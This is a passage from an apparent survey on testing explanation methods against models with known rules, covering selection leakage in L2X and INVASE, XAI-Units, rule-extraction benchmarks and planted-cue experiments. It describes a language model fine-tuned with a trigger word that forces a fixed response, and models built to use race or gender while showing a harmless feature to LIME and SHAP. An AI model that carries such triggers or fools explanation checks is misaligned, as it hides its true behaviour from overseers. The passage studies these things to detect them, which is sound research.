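The picker can even pass the answer itself to the predictor. On the running rule, it could work out the output, reveal N if the output is 1, and reveal nothing if it is 0. The predictor then only has to check whether N's position is filled. A second proof, covering this case, shows that if the features fully determine the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution reveals at most one feature per instance, and that feature need not be related to the label.

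The table compares the three strategies. The penalty is the average loss under INVASE's scoring. The last two columns use an independent predictor that gives the true probabilities for any set of revealed features but has not learned the picker's selection patterns.

| Features revealed | Penalty | Joint predictor's accuracy | Probability the independent predictor gives the right label | Independent predictor's accuracy |
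|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and the active feature | 2λ | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| The active feature only | λ | 100% | 3/4 | 100% |
| N if the output is 1, otherwise nothing | λ/2 | 100% | 1/2 | 50% |

Joint training cannot tell these strategies apart by accuracy, so it prefers the cheapest, which is the worst explanation.

L2X did something close to this on MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. When Jethani and colleagues limited it to revealing one pixel per image, its predictor still classified 96.0% of test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels. The pixel's value alone can't carry that much information, but its position can encode the digit if each of the ten digits is assigned a different position.

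Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, an independent predictor trained on randomly masked instances, to detect such codes. Each feature has an even chance of being revealed regardless of the instance, so the pattern of revealed features contains no information about the label. Given the single pixels selected by L2X, EVAL-X identified the digit correctly 11.4% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3% for INVASE and from 92.8% to 56.9% for BASE-X, but only from 93.8% to 86.7% for REAL-X. An older check, which trains a new model on the selected features, would have missed the problem because the new model could learn the same code.

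Part of each drop on images could come from how EVAL-X was trained. Each of the 784 pixels had an even chance of being shown, so nearly every training image showed between 340 and 440 of them. EVAL-X was therefore not trained on images that are almost entirely hidden. The data sets with eleven features don't have this problem, because all 2,048 possible sets of revealed features are equally likely in training.

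EVAL-X also detects codes better than it detects a missing selector. In the second row of the table above, leaving out S lowers the independent predictor's confidence from 1 to 3/4, but the predicted label is still always right. The published results show the same weakness. On the first x₁₁ data set, EVAL-X's accuracy was 68.6% with REAL-X's features and 68.4% with L2X's, even though REAL-X always found x₁₁ and L2X found it in only a quarter of instances.

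REAL-X uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns from random selections, and the picker is trained to make selections that this predictor does well on. On the running rule, revealing S as well as the active feature raises the log probability of the right label by ln(4/3), or 0.288. An ideal REAL-X would therefore include S when λ is below 0.288 and drop it when λ is higher. Jethani and colleagues used values of 0.05 and 0.1 on the x₁₁ data. Even with a small λ, REAL-X may not select S where A and B agree, because {A, B} then fixes the output with the same penalty.

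Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X. These ranks measure plausibility, since the radiologists judged whether the highlighted regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart.

### Picking the selector first

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) showed in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that REAL-X had reduced leakage but not eliminated it. They define a picker as leaking if its choice gives information about the label or about features it left hidden. They prove that, to avoid leaking, a picker must make the probability of each selection depend only on the values of the selected features.

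For the running rule, revealing {S, A} when S = 1 and {S, B} when S = 0 meets the condition, because the choice depends only on S, which is revealed. Revealing only A when S = 1 violates the condition, because S is hidden and changing it changes the selection.

An independent predictor doesn't prevent leakage because the picker can still use the label to choose which features to reveal. For every instance of the running rule, at least one of A and B equals the label. If the picker always reveals such a feature, the predictor can get every label right from one feature per instance. Without leakage, a picker limited to one feature would have to reveal the same one for every instance, and accuracy would be at most 75%.

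Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on data with ten binary features, all 1,024 instances equally likely, and a label equal to the square of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀. In each pair, one feature matters only if the other is 1. Because they knew the whole distribution, they could closely approximate the smallest error that any selection method could achieve with a given number of features without leaking. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had smaller errors than that, which showed that they leaked. TabNet predicted the label perfectly with only two features, which is impossible for a predictor that knows only two of the ten.

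Their own method, SUWR ("sequential unmasking without reversion"), starts with every feature hidden. At each step it either stops or reveals another feature. It bases this decision only on the values already revealed and never hides a feature again, so hidden values can't affect the selection.

The method must choose the first feature before any values are revealed, which suits a rule with a selector. On the running rule, a method that reveals S first needs exactly one more feature, for a total of two. If it starts with A, it needs S next, and also B when S = 0, for an average of 2.5. The accurate policy that reveals the fewest features on average starts with S for every instance, which is also the executed path when the rule tests S first.

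SUWR learned to reveal x₁₁ first on the x₁₁ data, and its selector recall was 100% on all three data sets. The table gives the results, averaged over five runs, for the data set that switches between f_A and f_B. The last column is the probability that the predictor scores a random instance with label 1 above a random instance with label 0, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Selector recall | Recall | False discovery rate | Predictive performance |
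|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% | 0.792 |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810 |
| Predictor given the correct features | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.818 |

Jethani and colleagues had used the same formula but got quite different figures. REAL-X's false discovery rate was 10.7% in their experiment and 41.9% in this one, and L2X's selector recall was 24.3% in theirs and 56.5% in this one. The two teams trained and tuned the methods separately. Both found that REAL-X picks x₁₁ and that L2X and INVASE often don't. Because the exact figures varied so much between the experiments, small differences between methods in either table deserve little weight.

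SUWR guarantees that its own predictor used only the revealed features. If someone trained SUWR to imitate a bank's model, the revealed features would be enough for SUWR to predict the bank's decision, but the bank's model might have used others. The x₁₁ experiments compare the picked features with the formula that produced the labels, so they test whether a method can learn which features are informative about the label. None of them involves a separate model with a known rule.

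### Hand-built networks for one behaviour at a time

XAI-Units (2025) includes hand-built networks with known rules. Lee and colleagues also trained a network on each data set for comparison. They tested attribution methods on 1,000 instances per data set and repeated everything five times with new random models. Most data sets had ten features.

In the interaction test, a 0/1 feature sets the weight of a continuous feature. In the cancellation test, extra 0/1 features can cancel the effect of continuous ones. Lee and colleagues give the example of a normal temperature, which usually suggests a lower risk of death but means little if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Two other tests use a plain AND and a plain OR, with true coded as +1 and false as −1. The last test in the table has features that cannot affect the predicted probabilities.

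The figures are errors on the hand-built networks, so 0 is perfect. The first four columns give the mean squared difference from the reference scores, and the last column gives a measure that penalises giving credit to irrelevant features.

| Method | Interaction | Cancellation | AND | OR | Irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
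| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 62.9 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 | 3.287 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.352 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.000 |

The perfect scores in the interaction column probably don't show that gradient methods find selectors, the 0/1 features that set another feature's weight. Suppose a continuous feature has weight 1 when the selector is 0 and weight 3 when it is 1. When both features equal 1, the output is 3. With a baseline of zero, exact Shapley values give 2 to the continuous feature and 1 to the selector. If the reference gives all 3 to the continuous feature, exact Shapley values count as wrong and a method that ignores the selector counts as right. The pattern of errors is consistent with this explanation.

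The small network ReLU(x − 2c) shows cancellation, because c = 1 makes the output 0 for any x up to 2. At x = 1 and c = 1, the input to the ReLU is negative all along the path from a baseline of zero. Every derivative on the path is therefore 0, so integrated gradients assigns 0 to both features and hides the effect of c on x. The Shapley values are 1/2 for x and −1/2 for c, which shows that the two features have opposing effects. Lee and colleagues suggest that this mechanism explains why the three gradient-based methods had the same error of 0.175 and why sampled Shapley values did best.

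Integrated gradients had a cancellation error of only 0.060 on the trained network, although that network followed the rule less closely. Lee and colleagues speculate that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish together. Here, the hand-built network makes the method look worse than it may be on trained networks. In the interaction, AND and OR tests, integrated gradients instead did worse on the trained network, with errors of 0.034 to 0.084, compared with no error on the hand-built one.

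KernelSHAP had an error of 0.355 on AND and the sampling method had an error of 0.010, although both estimate Shapley values. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's error to its use of a linear model, but too few samples is a likelier cause. KernelSHAP weights its linear regression so that, with enough samples, the coefficients equal the exact Shapley values even for a non-linear function. A tester could check this explanation by increasing the number of samples.

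The AND column is also weaker evidence about sometimes relevant features than it seems. A single feature so rarely decides the output of a ten-feature AND that the averages mostly measure how the methods treat instances where changing any one feature would not change the output.

#### A fault in a software library

DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on irrelevant features. It compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a baseline input, and passes the differences back to the features as credit. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. The paper that introduced DeepLIFT recommends explaining the raw scores, then normalising the results to remove credit that is the same for every class.

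Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods, did the reverse, applying the step when explaining the probabilities and skipping it when explaining the raw scores. Switching to raw scores without the step reduced the error from 62.9 to 0.991, and adding the step reduced it to 0.000. The fault was therefore in the library, not the method. With a real model, a user would have seen unexpectedly large scores for some features and could not have known whether the model, the method or the library caused them.

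#### A language model with a planted rule

XAI-Units also has a test for language models. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give one fixed response whenever the prompt contains a trigger word and to answer normally otherwise. The trigger word acts as a selector because its presence makes the rest of the prompt irrelevant. The score measures how much of the attribution falls on the trigger word, and the best possible score is 1.

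They tested two versions of the model, the second of which obeys the trigger more reliably but has lost more of its general ability.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one piece of the prompt at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

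The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but they all score close to zero in the first. A tester with only the first version might have concluded that no method works on language models. The choice of method seems to matter less here than whether the model follows the planted rule closely enough.

Integrated gradients came last in both. The method moves gradually from the baseline to the instance, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Removing one piece at a time did best, partly because the rule was designed so that removing the single trigger changes the output. If the prompt contained two copies of the trigger, removing either one alone would change nothing, as in the earlier example of (1 OR 1). All these scores are for attributions computed from outside the model, so they do not measure whether the model could describe the rule if asked.

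### Importance by intervention

A more recent framework takes its reference scores from the model under test. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the importance of a part of the input as

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j),

which is the fall in the model's output when the tester removes or alters that part. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds from 2023 in which the combination of beak, wings, feet and other parts determines the species. Taking the wings off a photograph of a real bird would leave a strange image. Here the tester can redraw the bird without wings, and the training data include birds with missing parts, so the model has met such images before.

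The scores come from the model, so they remain valid even if the model is inaccurate. This avoids the blame problem, which matters in practice because one of the three models in the study was right only about 63% of the time.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the idea to three kinds of data. The first was black silhouettes of the birds, in 47 classes. For the second, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from the centre, which turns a bird into a series of up to 1,251 numbers. Removing a wing then changes a stretch of the series. The third was a table with three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and the rule

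0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

Each intervention in the table lowers one feature by one step. The results are similarities to the reference, with a maximum of 1. A dash means the study did not run the method on those data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
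| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE, which hides random regions | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, which scores windows of a series | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE, which derives rules from nearby instances | – | – | 0.784 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method works best everywhere. For the silhouettes, the ranking also depends on the measure. LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest score, 0.932, on a second measure, which tests how well a method separates relevant pixels from others. The gradient methods score between 0.50 and 0.56 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance. LIME and KernelSHAP assign relevance to whole segments of the image, and the segmentation program separates the bird from the background. So they easily avoid the background, but they still don't give the right credit to each part of the bird. The gradient methods' similarity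 scores also vary so much between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, that differences in the third decimal place aren't meaningful.

The gradient method scores almost perfectly in the table because the reference, which lowers a feature by 0.01 and measures the change in the output, is itself an estimate of the gradient. The same circularity made gradients look perfect in *OpenXAI*. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME were all set to compare the instance with zero, so they did not measure the effect of a small change.

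The feature that contributes most to the total can also be the one whose small changes affect it least. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5, x₃ = 0.5, the three terms of the rule are 0.5, 0.177 and 0.088, which total 0.765. The first term is the largest, and setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the total to 0.265 and change the label. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by one step reduces the total by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0028 for x₂ and 0.0014 for x₃. For a model whose output rises with the total, a reference based on these small changes would rank x₁ last.

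The table also does not separate the classes of feature, because all three features carry weight, none is irrelevant and there is no selector. The framework could be applied to a rule that has irrelevant features and a selector. In the running rule, each feature has only two levels, so an intervention flips a 1 to a 0 and the non-zero scores mark pivotal features. For inputs that are already 0, the tester would also have to allow flips from 0 to 1.

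### Comparing rules with rules

Rule explanations are easier to score, because the recovered rule has the same form as the known one. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, generated 1,000 random classifiers for a credit data set. Each classifier has 2, 4, 6 or 8 conditions, such as an income below some limit, and gives a bad outcome to applicants who meet all of them. The method being tested can query the classifier but has no access to its conditions, and it must return a rule that explains one applicant's bad outcome.

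Geng and colleagues sort the answers into three groups.

- An exact rule has the same conditions as the classifier.
- A redundant rule has all of them and some unnecessary ones as well. It is true but longer than it needs to be.
- An inconsistent rule lacks at least one condition, so some applicants fit the rule and still get the good outcome.

Counting redundant and inconsistent rules separately is more informative than giving a single score. A redundant rule includes irrelevant features, whereas an applicant can meet every condition of an inconsistent rule and still get a different decision from the one it states.

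The tests covered two existing methods, Anchor and MinSetCover. Anchor builds a rule condition by condition and checks it on randomly sampled instances. MinSetCover looks for the shortest rule with no exceptions in a given database. With two conditions, 61.7% of Anchor's rules and 44.6% of MinSetCover's were consistent, counting both exact and redundant rules. With six, the figures fell to 7.8% and 1.3%. Most of Anchor's consistent rules were redundant.

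Both methods fail because they check too few instances. Suppose a candidate rule lacks a condition that 99% of applicants happen to meet. A check on 100 random applicants who fit the rule would find no exception 37% of the time, and the method would then accept the rule. Anchor is designed only to find rules that hold with high probability, so calling its rules "inconsistent" applies a stricter standard than it was meant to meet, but that standard is right for a user who reads the rule as a guarantee.

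Geng and colleagues' own methods search for exceptions to a candidate rule rather than relying on a sample to contain one. They keep the rule's features fixed and use GeCo, a counterfactual method, to look for a change to the other features that produces the good outcome. If GeCo finds one, the rule is incomplete, and the changed features are candidates for the missing condition. Two versions of this approach returned the exact rule for all the synthetic classifiers. A third, which built rules without GeCo, returned inconsistent rules for 11% of the classifiers with eight conditions.

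The same team reported that 87.0% of Anchor's rules and 97.4% of MinSetCover's were inconsistent for a classifier trained on real census data. They had no known rule to check against, so they used GeCo to search for exceptions. Their own two GeCo-based methods had also used it to build rules, so any exception GeCo could not find would make those methods look more consistent than they were. These methods still produced inconsistent rules for 16% and 23% of instances on the largest data set. The synthetic results are stronger evidence because checking them didn't depend on GeCo.

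The synthetic classifiers, however, have no selector. Each is a list of conditions joined by AND, so every applicant with the bad outcome has the same correct explanation. The test shows whether a method can separate the conditions a classifier uses from those it never uses. A classifier like the running rule would also require the method to change its explanation from one instance to the next.

#### Choosing among supplied rules

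A newer test has rules that do change between instances. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, present FLUENT, which explains an image by choosing one rule from a list written by experts. Their synthetic benchmark has 16 concepts, each drawn as a distinct pattern, and three classes with two rules each. Every rule mentions eight concepts. One rule for the class Kallow, for example, requires

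- Alorn or Vornex,
- Krad or Zandool, and
- none of Guffit, Smeek, Hebda and Wexil.

The other Kallow rule requires Frib or Voop instead of Krad or Zandool, which must both be absent. Across the six rules, twelve concepts matter for some images but not others. The remaining four, Floom, Opple, Yintar and Zorf, appear in the images but never matter.

FLUENT trains one network to predict the class and a separate detector for each concept. It then combines their outputs, allowing for how often each one is wrong, and picks the rule with the most support. The table gives results on 300 images for four of the twelve pretrained vision networks that Mirhaji and colleagues started from.

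| Pretrained network | Class predicted correctly | Concepts detected correctly | Right rule chosen | Chosen rule belongs to the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7% | 92.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Swin-B | 99.0% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 99.0% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 85.3% |

Each class fits two rules, so a system that always predicted the class correctly and then guessed the rule would be right half the time. A variant of ConvNeXt V2-L with different pretraining did little better, choosing the right rule for 54.0% of images. It predicted the class correctly for more than 94% of images, but its concept detectors were right only 56.9% of the time. Checking only whether the explanation fit the class would not have revealed this failure, much as overall recall did not reveal the missing selector in L2X and INVASE.

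The ResNet-50 row shows that FLUENT's explanations describe the image rather than the classifier. The classifier was right for 39.0% of images, while the chosen rule belonged to the right class for 85.3%. So for at least 46% of images, FLUENT gave a rule for a class that the classifier had not predicted. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen rule does not reconstruct how the classifier decided. The benchmark therefore tests whether the system recognises which expert rule an image satisfies, rather than whether its explanations are faithful to the classifier.

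The four irrelevant concepts add little to the test because none of the six supplied rules mentions them. FLUENT therefore can't choose an explanation that includes them, however poor its detectors are. To find out whether it can reject an irrelevant concept, a tester would have to add competing rules, such as a copy of the Kallow rule that also requires Floom. Even then, FLUENT would only be choosing between supplied rules, which is easier than building a rule from all the available conditions, as Anchor has to do.

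## What a pass or a failure says about real models

A test on a known rule shows how an explanation method behaves on that rule. Developers usually want to know whether to believe the method's output for a model whose rule nobody knows, such as a credit model or an image classifier. This requires a further inference from the test result, and a failure supports a much stronger inference than a pass does.

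### What a failure refutes

A single mistake on a small, artificial network is enough to refute the claim that a method correctly identifies the features used by every neural network. A defender can narrow the claim to networks trained on real data, but must then explain why the method would not make the same mistake on them.

Before blaming a method for a failure, the tester has to check that the reference matches what the method claims to compute, that the model follows the rule, and that the software implements the method. For example, if SHAP fails a test against the executed path, this shows only that its scores shouldn't be treated as a list of the features the model read. DeepLIFT's large error on irrelevant features was evidence only against the Captum library's implementation of it.

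Even a sound refutation doesn't show how often the method fails in practice. A method might fail on half the instances of the running rule and on one in a thousand of a bank's decisions, or the reverse. One failure is enough to rule out the guarantee a regulator might want. But a developer who only needs the method to be usually right has to know its error rate on models like the one in use, which can't be measured on the running rule.

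### What a pass supports

A pass can also refute a general claim, but only a pessimistic one, such as "no attribution method can detect a selector". It can't show that the method works on other rules, even very similar ones.

A perfect result on one rule may not carry over to another, even when both have four binary features. Suppose a tester uses exact Shapley values to find the pivotal features, selecting every feature whose absolute score is above 0.2. This gives the right answer at all 16 instances of the running rule, but it fails on the four-feature tree that Marques-Silva and Huang used to argue against Shapley values. When every feature in that tree is 0, x₁ has the largest absolute score although it is not pivotal, so no threshold can select the three pivotal features without also selecting x₁.

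Passing on more rules puts a tighter limit on how often the method fails. If the tester draws 20 rules at random from a defined family and the method passes on all of them, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the method fails on fewer than 14% of the rules in the family. If it passes on all of 300 rules, the limit falls to 1%. These limits don't apply to a trained network without another assumption, because the network is not a random draw from the tester's family of rules.

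### The premise that links simple models to real ones

In their paper on the film and beer reviews, Camburu and colleagues argue that characteristics explanation methods show on simple models are likely to persist on complex networks. They consider a rule-based model not unrealistic because researchers have found networks that sometimes rely on simple combinations of input features. *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, an earlier paper from the same group (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019), describes one such case. Networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another may rely heavily on single words, treating "outdoors" as a sign that it does and "sleeping" as a sign that the two conflict.

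This argument works better for faults than for successes. If networks sometimes behave like simple rules, a method that fails on simple rules will sometimes fail on networks. For a success to carry over, networks would have to behave like the tested rules in nearly all the decisions that users want explained, and the argument assumes only that they sometimes do. A success may also fail to carry over because, according to the 2019 paper, models trained on synthetic data may learn simpler functions than real tasks require, which could make them easier to explain.

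How far a success carries over also depends on how the real model differs from the toy.

Real inputs are usually numerous and correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the running rule, suppose N copies A, and two equally accurate networks use S and B in the same way, but one uses A and the other uses N. A faithful ranking puts A above N for the first network and N above A for the second, so it changes if retraining produces the other network. A ranking that stays the same is wrong for one of the networks, and a ranking that leaves A and N unordered is incomplete. A method can still explain one fixed network correctly, but a pass on that network is weak evidence of what the method will report after retraining.

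In images and text, the relevant feature is often a group of inputs. A bird's wing covers thousands of pixels and appears in a different place in each photograph. Changing one pixel almost never changes the label, so no pixel may be pivotal even though the species label depends on the wing. A table with one column per feature can't test whether a method groups the right pixels together.

Trained networks also spread a computation over many neurons, whereas a hand-built network may use only two. This difference can improve or worsen test results. In Lee and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients did better on the trained network than on the hand-built one when features cancelled each other, and worse when they interacted.

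Few real models ignore a feature as completely as the running rule ignores B when S = 1. Consider a model that outputs 0.9·A + 0.1·B when S = 1 and 0.1·A + 0.9·B when S = 0, and labels anything above 0.5 as 1. It gives every instance the same label as the running rule, but both A and B always affect its score. A reference that lists the features used would need an arbitrary cut-off to leave out B when S = 1. Numerical references such as Shapley values don't need one, so evidence from tests that use them probably transfers better to models like this.

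The last difference is that developers can adjust their methods to a public benchmark until they do well on it. For example, a method that always selects two features per decision has an advantage on the running rule that it would lose on a model using five. The tester can reduce this problem by drawing new rules after the developers have frozen their settings.

A failure on a toy classifier is a reasonable warning about real models. If a method misses the selector in a rule with four features, it would be rash to assume that it finds selectors in a large network. A pass is only weak evidence that the method can be trusted on real models, and the best way to strengthen that evidence is to test the method on models that are closer to real ones but whose workings are still partly known.

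### Real data with a planted cue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, used real photographs and a standard 34-layer image network, but altered the data so that only a planted cue could predict the label. Their main experiment worked like this:

1. They took photographs of two bird species and replaced each label by a coin flip. Nothing in the photographs now predicted the label, so the best possible expected accuracy was 50%.
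2. They altered every photograph whose new label was positive, for example by adding a watermark, and left the others alone.
3. They trained a network on the result. A network with high accuracy must have used the alteration.

More generally, if each label is kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, the expected accuracy of a network that doesn't use the alteration is at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With 200 test photographs, a network guessing would reach 95% accuracy by luck less than once in 10⁴³ attempts.

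Randomising the labels fixes a flaw in earlier tests. Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and assumed that the network used only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone, so the assumption was wrong.

The reference region includes every place where an alteration could appear, because a network can also use the absence of an alteration to classify an image. For example, if positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the empty top edge.

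Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: blurring, brightness, hue, pixel noise and watermarks. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they measured how much of the total absolute attribution fell inside the reference region, expecting nearly all of it to. None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) reached that level consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Spreading the attribution evenly would have given 40%.

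The methods were also often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence, so they could mislead a user about the reason for a negative prediction. SHAP assigned more importance to watermarks that were easier to see, although the networks relied just as heavily on faint ones. This is a problem for users looking for unwanted cues, because they most need an explanation method for the cues they can't easily see.

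Results on text were similar. Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews with random labels and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The network was more than 97% accurate, so it was relying on the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the network's attention weight, which some researchers treat as an explanation. Models that first select some words and then classify from those words alone did far better, with nearly perfect selections in most settings. They did worse when only the articles in one half of the review carried the label, because they also selected some articles from the other half.

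High accuracy proves that the network used the altered region, but not that it used only that region. A network could detect that a patch has been brightened by comparing it with the rest of the photograph. The surroundings would then be suppressors, and some attribution to them would be correct. Zhou and colleagues treat any attribution outside the region as misleading, which is safer for watermarks than for changes in brightness or hue.

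A second experiment is a weaker test than the main one, where r = 0.5. It varied r between 0.5 and 1, so that the birds became informative again, and required the altered region to receive a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 70% for r = 0.8. This formula divides the network's accuracy between the two groups of pixels, whereas SHAP divides the output for a single image. A method can therefore divide the output correctly and still give the altered region less than the required share.

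Even so, the main experiment answers the objection that faults appear only in toy models. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, a developer train a model that is guaranteed to use a known cue and check whether the chosen method finds it. The developer can use the same data, type of network and software for both models, so the result depends much less on the premise about simple models. In 2025, Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to text, using a language model with a trigger word.

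### A trained model with words it did not need

In 2019, Camburu and colleagues instead left the data and labels unchanged and looked for decisions where they could prove that a trained model had not needed certain words.

The model predicts ratings from beer reviews in two stages. The first network selects some words, and the second predicts the rating from those words alone. The unselected words can still matter because the choice of words can itself carry information, as it can in L2X and INVASE. In an invented example, the first network selects only "very" from "very good", and the second has learned that "very" on its own means a top rating. "Good" therefore affects the rating even though it isn't selected.

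To remove such cases, they fed the selected words back into the model without the rest of the review. If the model selected the same words again, it gave the same rating, and they classed the discarded words as contributing nothing. The invented model would select nothing if given only "very", so that review would be excluded. From the remaining reviews, they kept only those with at least one clearly relevant word, meaning a selected word whose removal changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

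An explanation now contains a definite error if it ranks a discarded word above a clearly relevant one. The table gives two error rates for each of three separately trained models, one model per aspect of the beer. The first is the percentage of reviews in which the explanation ranked a discarded word first. The second is the percentage in which it ranked at least one discarded word above a clearly relevant one.

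| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2, 24.4 | 14.8, 32.1 | 2.9, 13.9 |
| SHAP | 4.7, 16.8 | 4.2, 13.5 | 2.7, 9.2 |
| L2X | 6.6, 28.9 | 13.0, 31.6 | 12.8, 29.8 |

All three methods are far better than chance, since a random ranking would put a discarded word first in most reviews. But for aroma, LIME and L2X ranked a word the model did not need as the most important in about one review in seven or eight.

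The figures count most heavily against L2X, because it is the only one of the three meant to find a sufficient set of words. L2X was also at a disadvantage, because Camburu and colleagues made it select more words than the models had. They set the number to the average that human annotators had highlighted (23, 18 and 13 for the three aspects), while the models had selected about 17, 11 and 9. SHAP and LIME average over altered reviews, in which a discarded word may matter, so some of their "errors" may correctly describe how the model behaves on those reviews.

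The proof also has a small gap, because it shows only that removing all the discarded words together leaves the rating unchanged. Two of them could still cancel each other, as the good smell and bad taste do in the later example, and removing either one alone would then change the rating. It is therefore safer to describe the discarded words as "not needed" than as having "zero contribution".

Camburu and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient. A method that fails has made a mistake about a real trained network, but one that passes may still make other kinds of mistakes. The rates also describe only the reviews kept by both filters, which were about 23% of the appearance reviews, 12% of the aroma reviews and 20% of the palate reviews. In these reviews the model depended strongly on one or two words, which may make them easier to explain than the rest.

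A third way to get closer to real models is to make a network carry out a known algorithm. A compiler can translate a short program into weights, so the tester knows every intermediate step and the output. As with any hand-built network, the weights may be very different from trained ones. Alternatively, the tester can train the network with an extra penalty whenever a chosen internal unit does not hold the value that the algorithm computes at that step. For the running rule, one unit might have to hold S AND A. The tester checks this by copying the unit's value from one instance into another and seeing whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Such a network supports claims about the order of the computation, which neither planted cues nor discarded words can do. A pass would still cover only algorithms that someone could write down.

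### Equally accurate models that work differently

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to any comparison with an ideal explanation. An ideal explanation fixed for each instance doesn't account for which model made the decision, and one fixed for each model, such as the logistic regression coefficients used in OpenXAI, doesn't account for which instance the method is explaining.

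A follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applies the objection to a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions in different ways. Someone choosing between such models might want to avoid the one that uses race or gender, and needs explanations that show the difference. But a method scored against a single answer key does better if it gives the same explanation for every model.

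They illustrate this with linear models. An explanation that gives both features positive scores, with the first larger, gets the maximum value on all six of OpenXAI's agreement measures whether the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01, although the second model barely uses its second feature. This is a fair criticism of those measures, which depend only on order and sign, but not a reason to give up references, because a measure that includes the size of the scores can tell the two models apart.

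The broader objection applies to any test with a fixed key, including the XAI-TRIS images and human-drawn boxes. It does not apply if the tester derives a key for each instance from the model itself, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do. When N copies A, a network that uses A and one that uses N then get different keys, because the tester runs each network on all 16 instances.

Rawal and colleagues would probably still object, because this reference depends on instances that never occur in the data. One of their principles is that a score for an explanation should not depend on how the model treats such instances. They therefore propose a measure called AXE, which uses neither a reference nor altered inputs. For each instance, AXE works as follows:

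1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the k instances in the data that are closest on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the original instance from its outputs for those neighbours.

The score is the share of instances for which this prediction is right. On this view, a feature is important if it helps someone predict what the model will do.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP. These models use race or gender to classify realistic inputs, but switch to a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. In ten cases from three data sets on credit and crime, they checked whether each measure scored the true explanation above the false one. AXE did so every time, scoring the true explanation 0.96 to 1.00 and the false one 0.68 to 0.77. A measure that adds noise to the top-ranked features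 failed in three cases, and one that adds noise to the lowest-ranked features failed in seven.

This result also means that LIME and SHAP could pass every test on the running rule, which isn't designed to deceive, and still give false explanations of a model whose owner wants to hide something.

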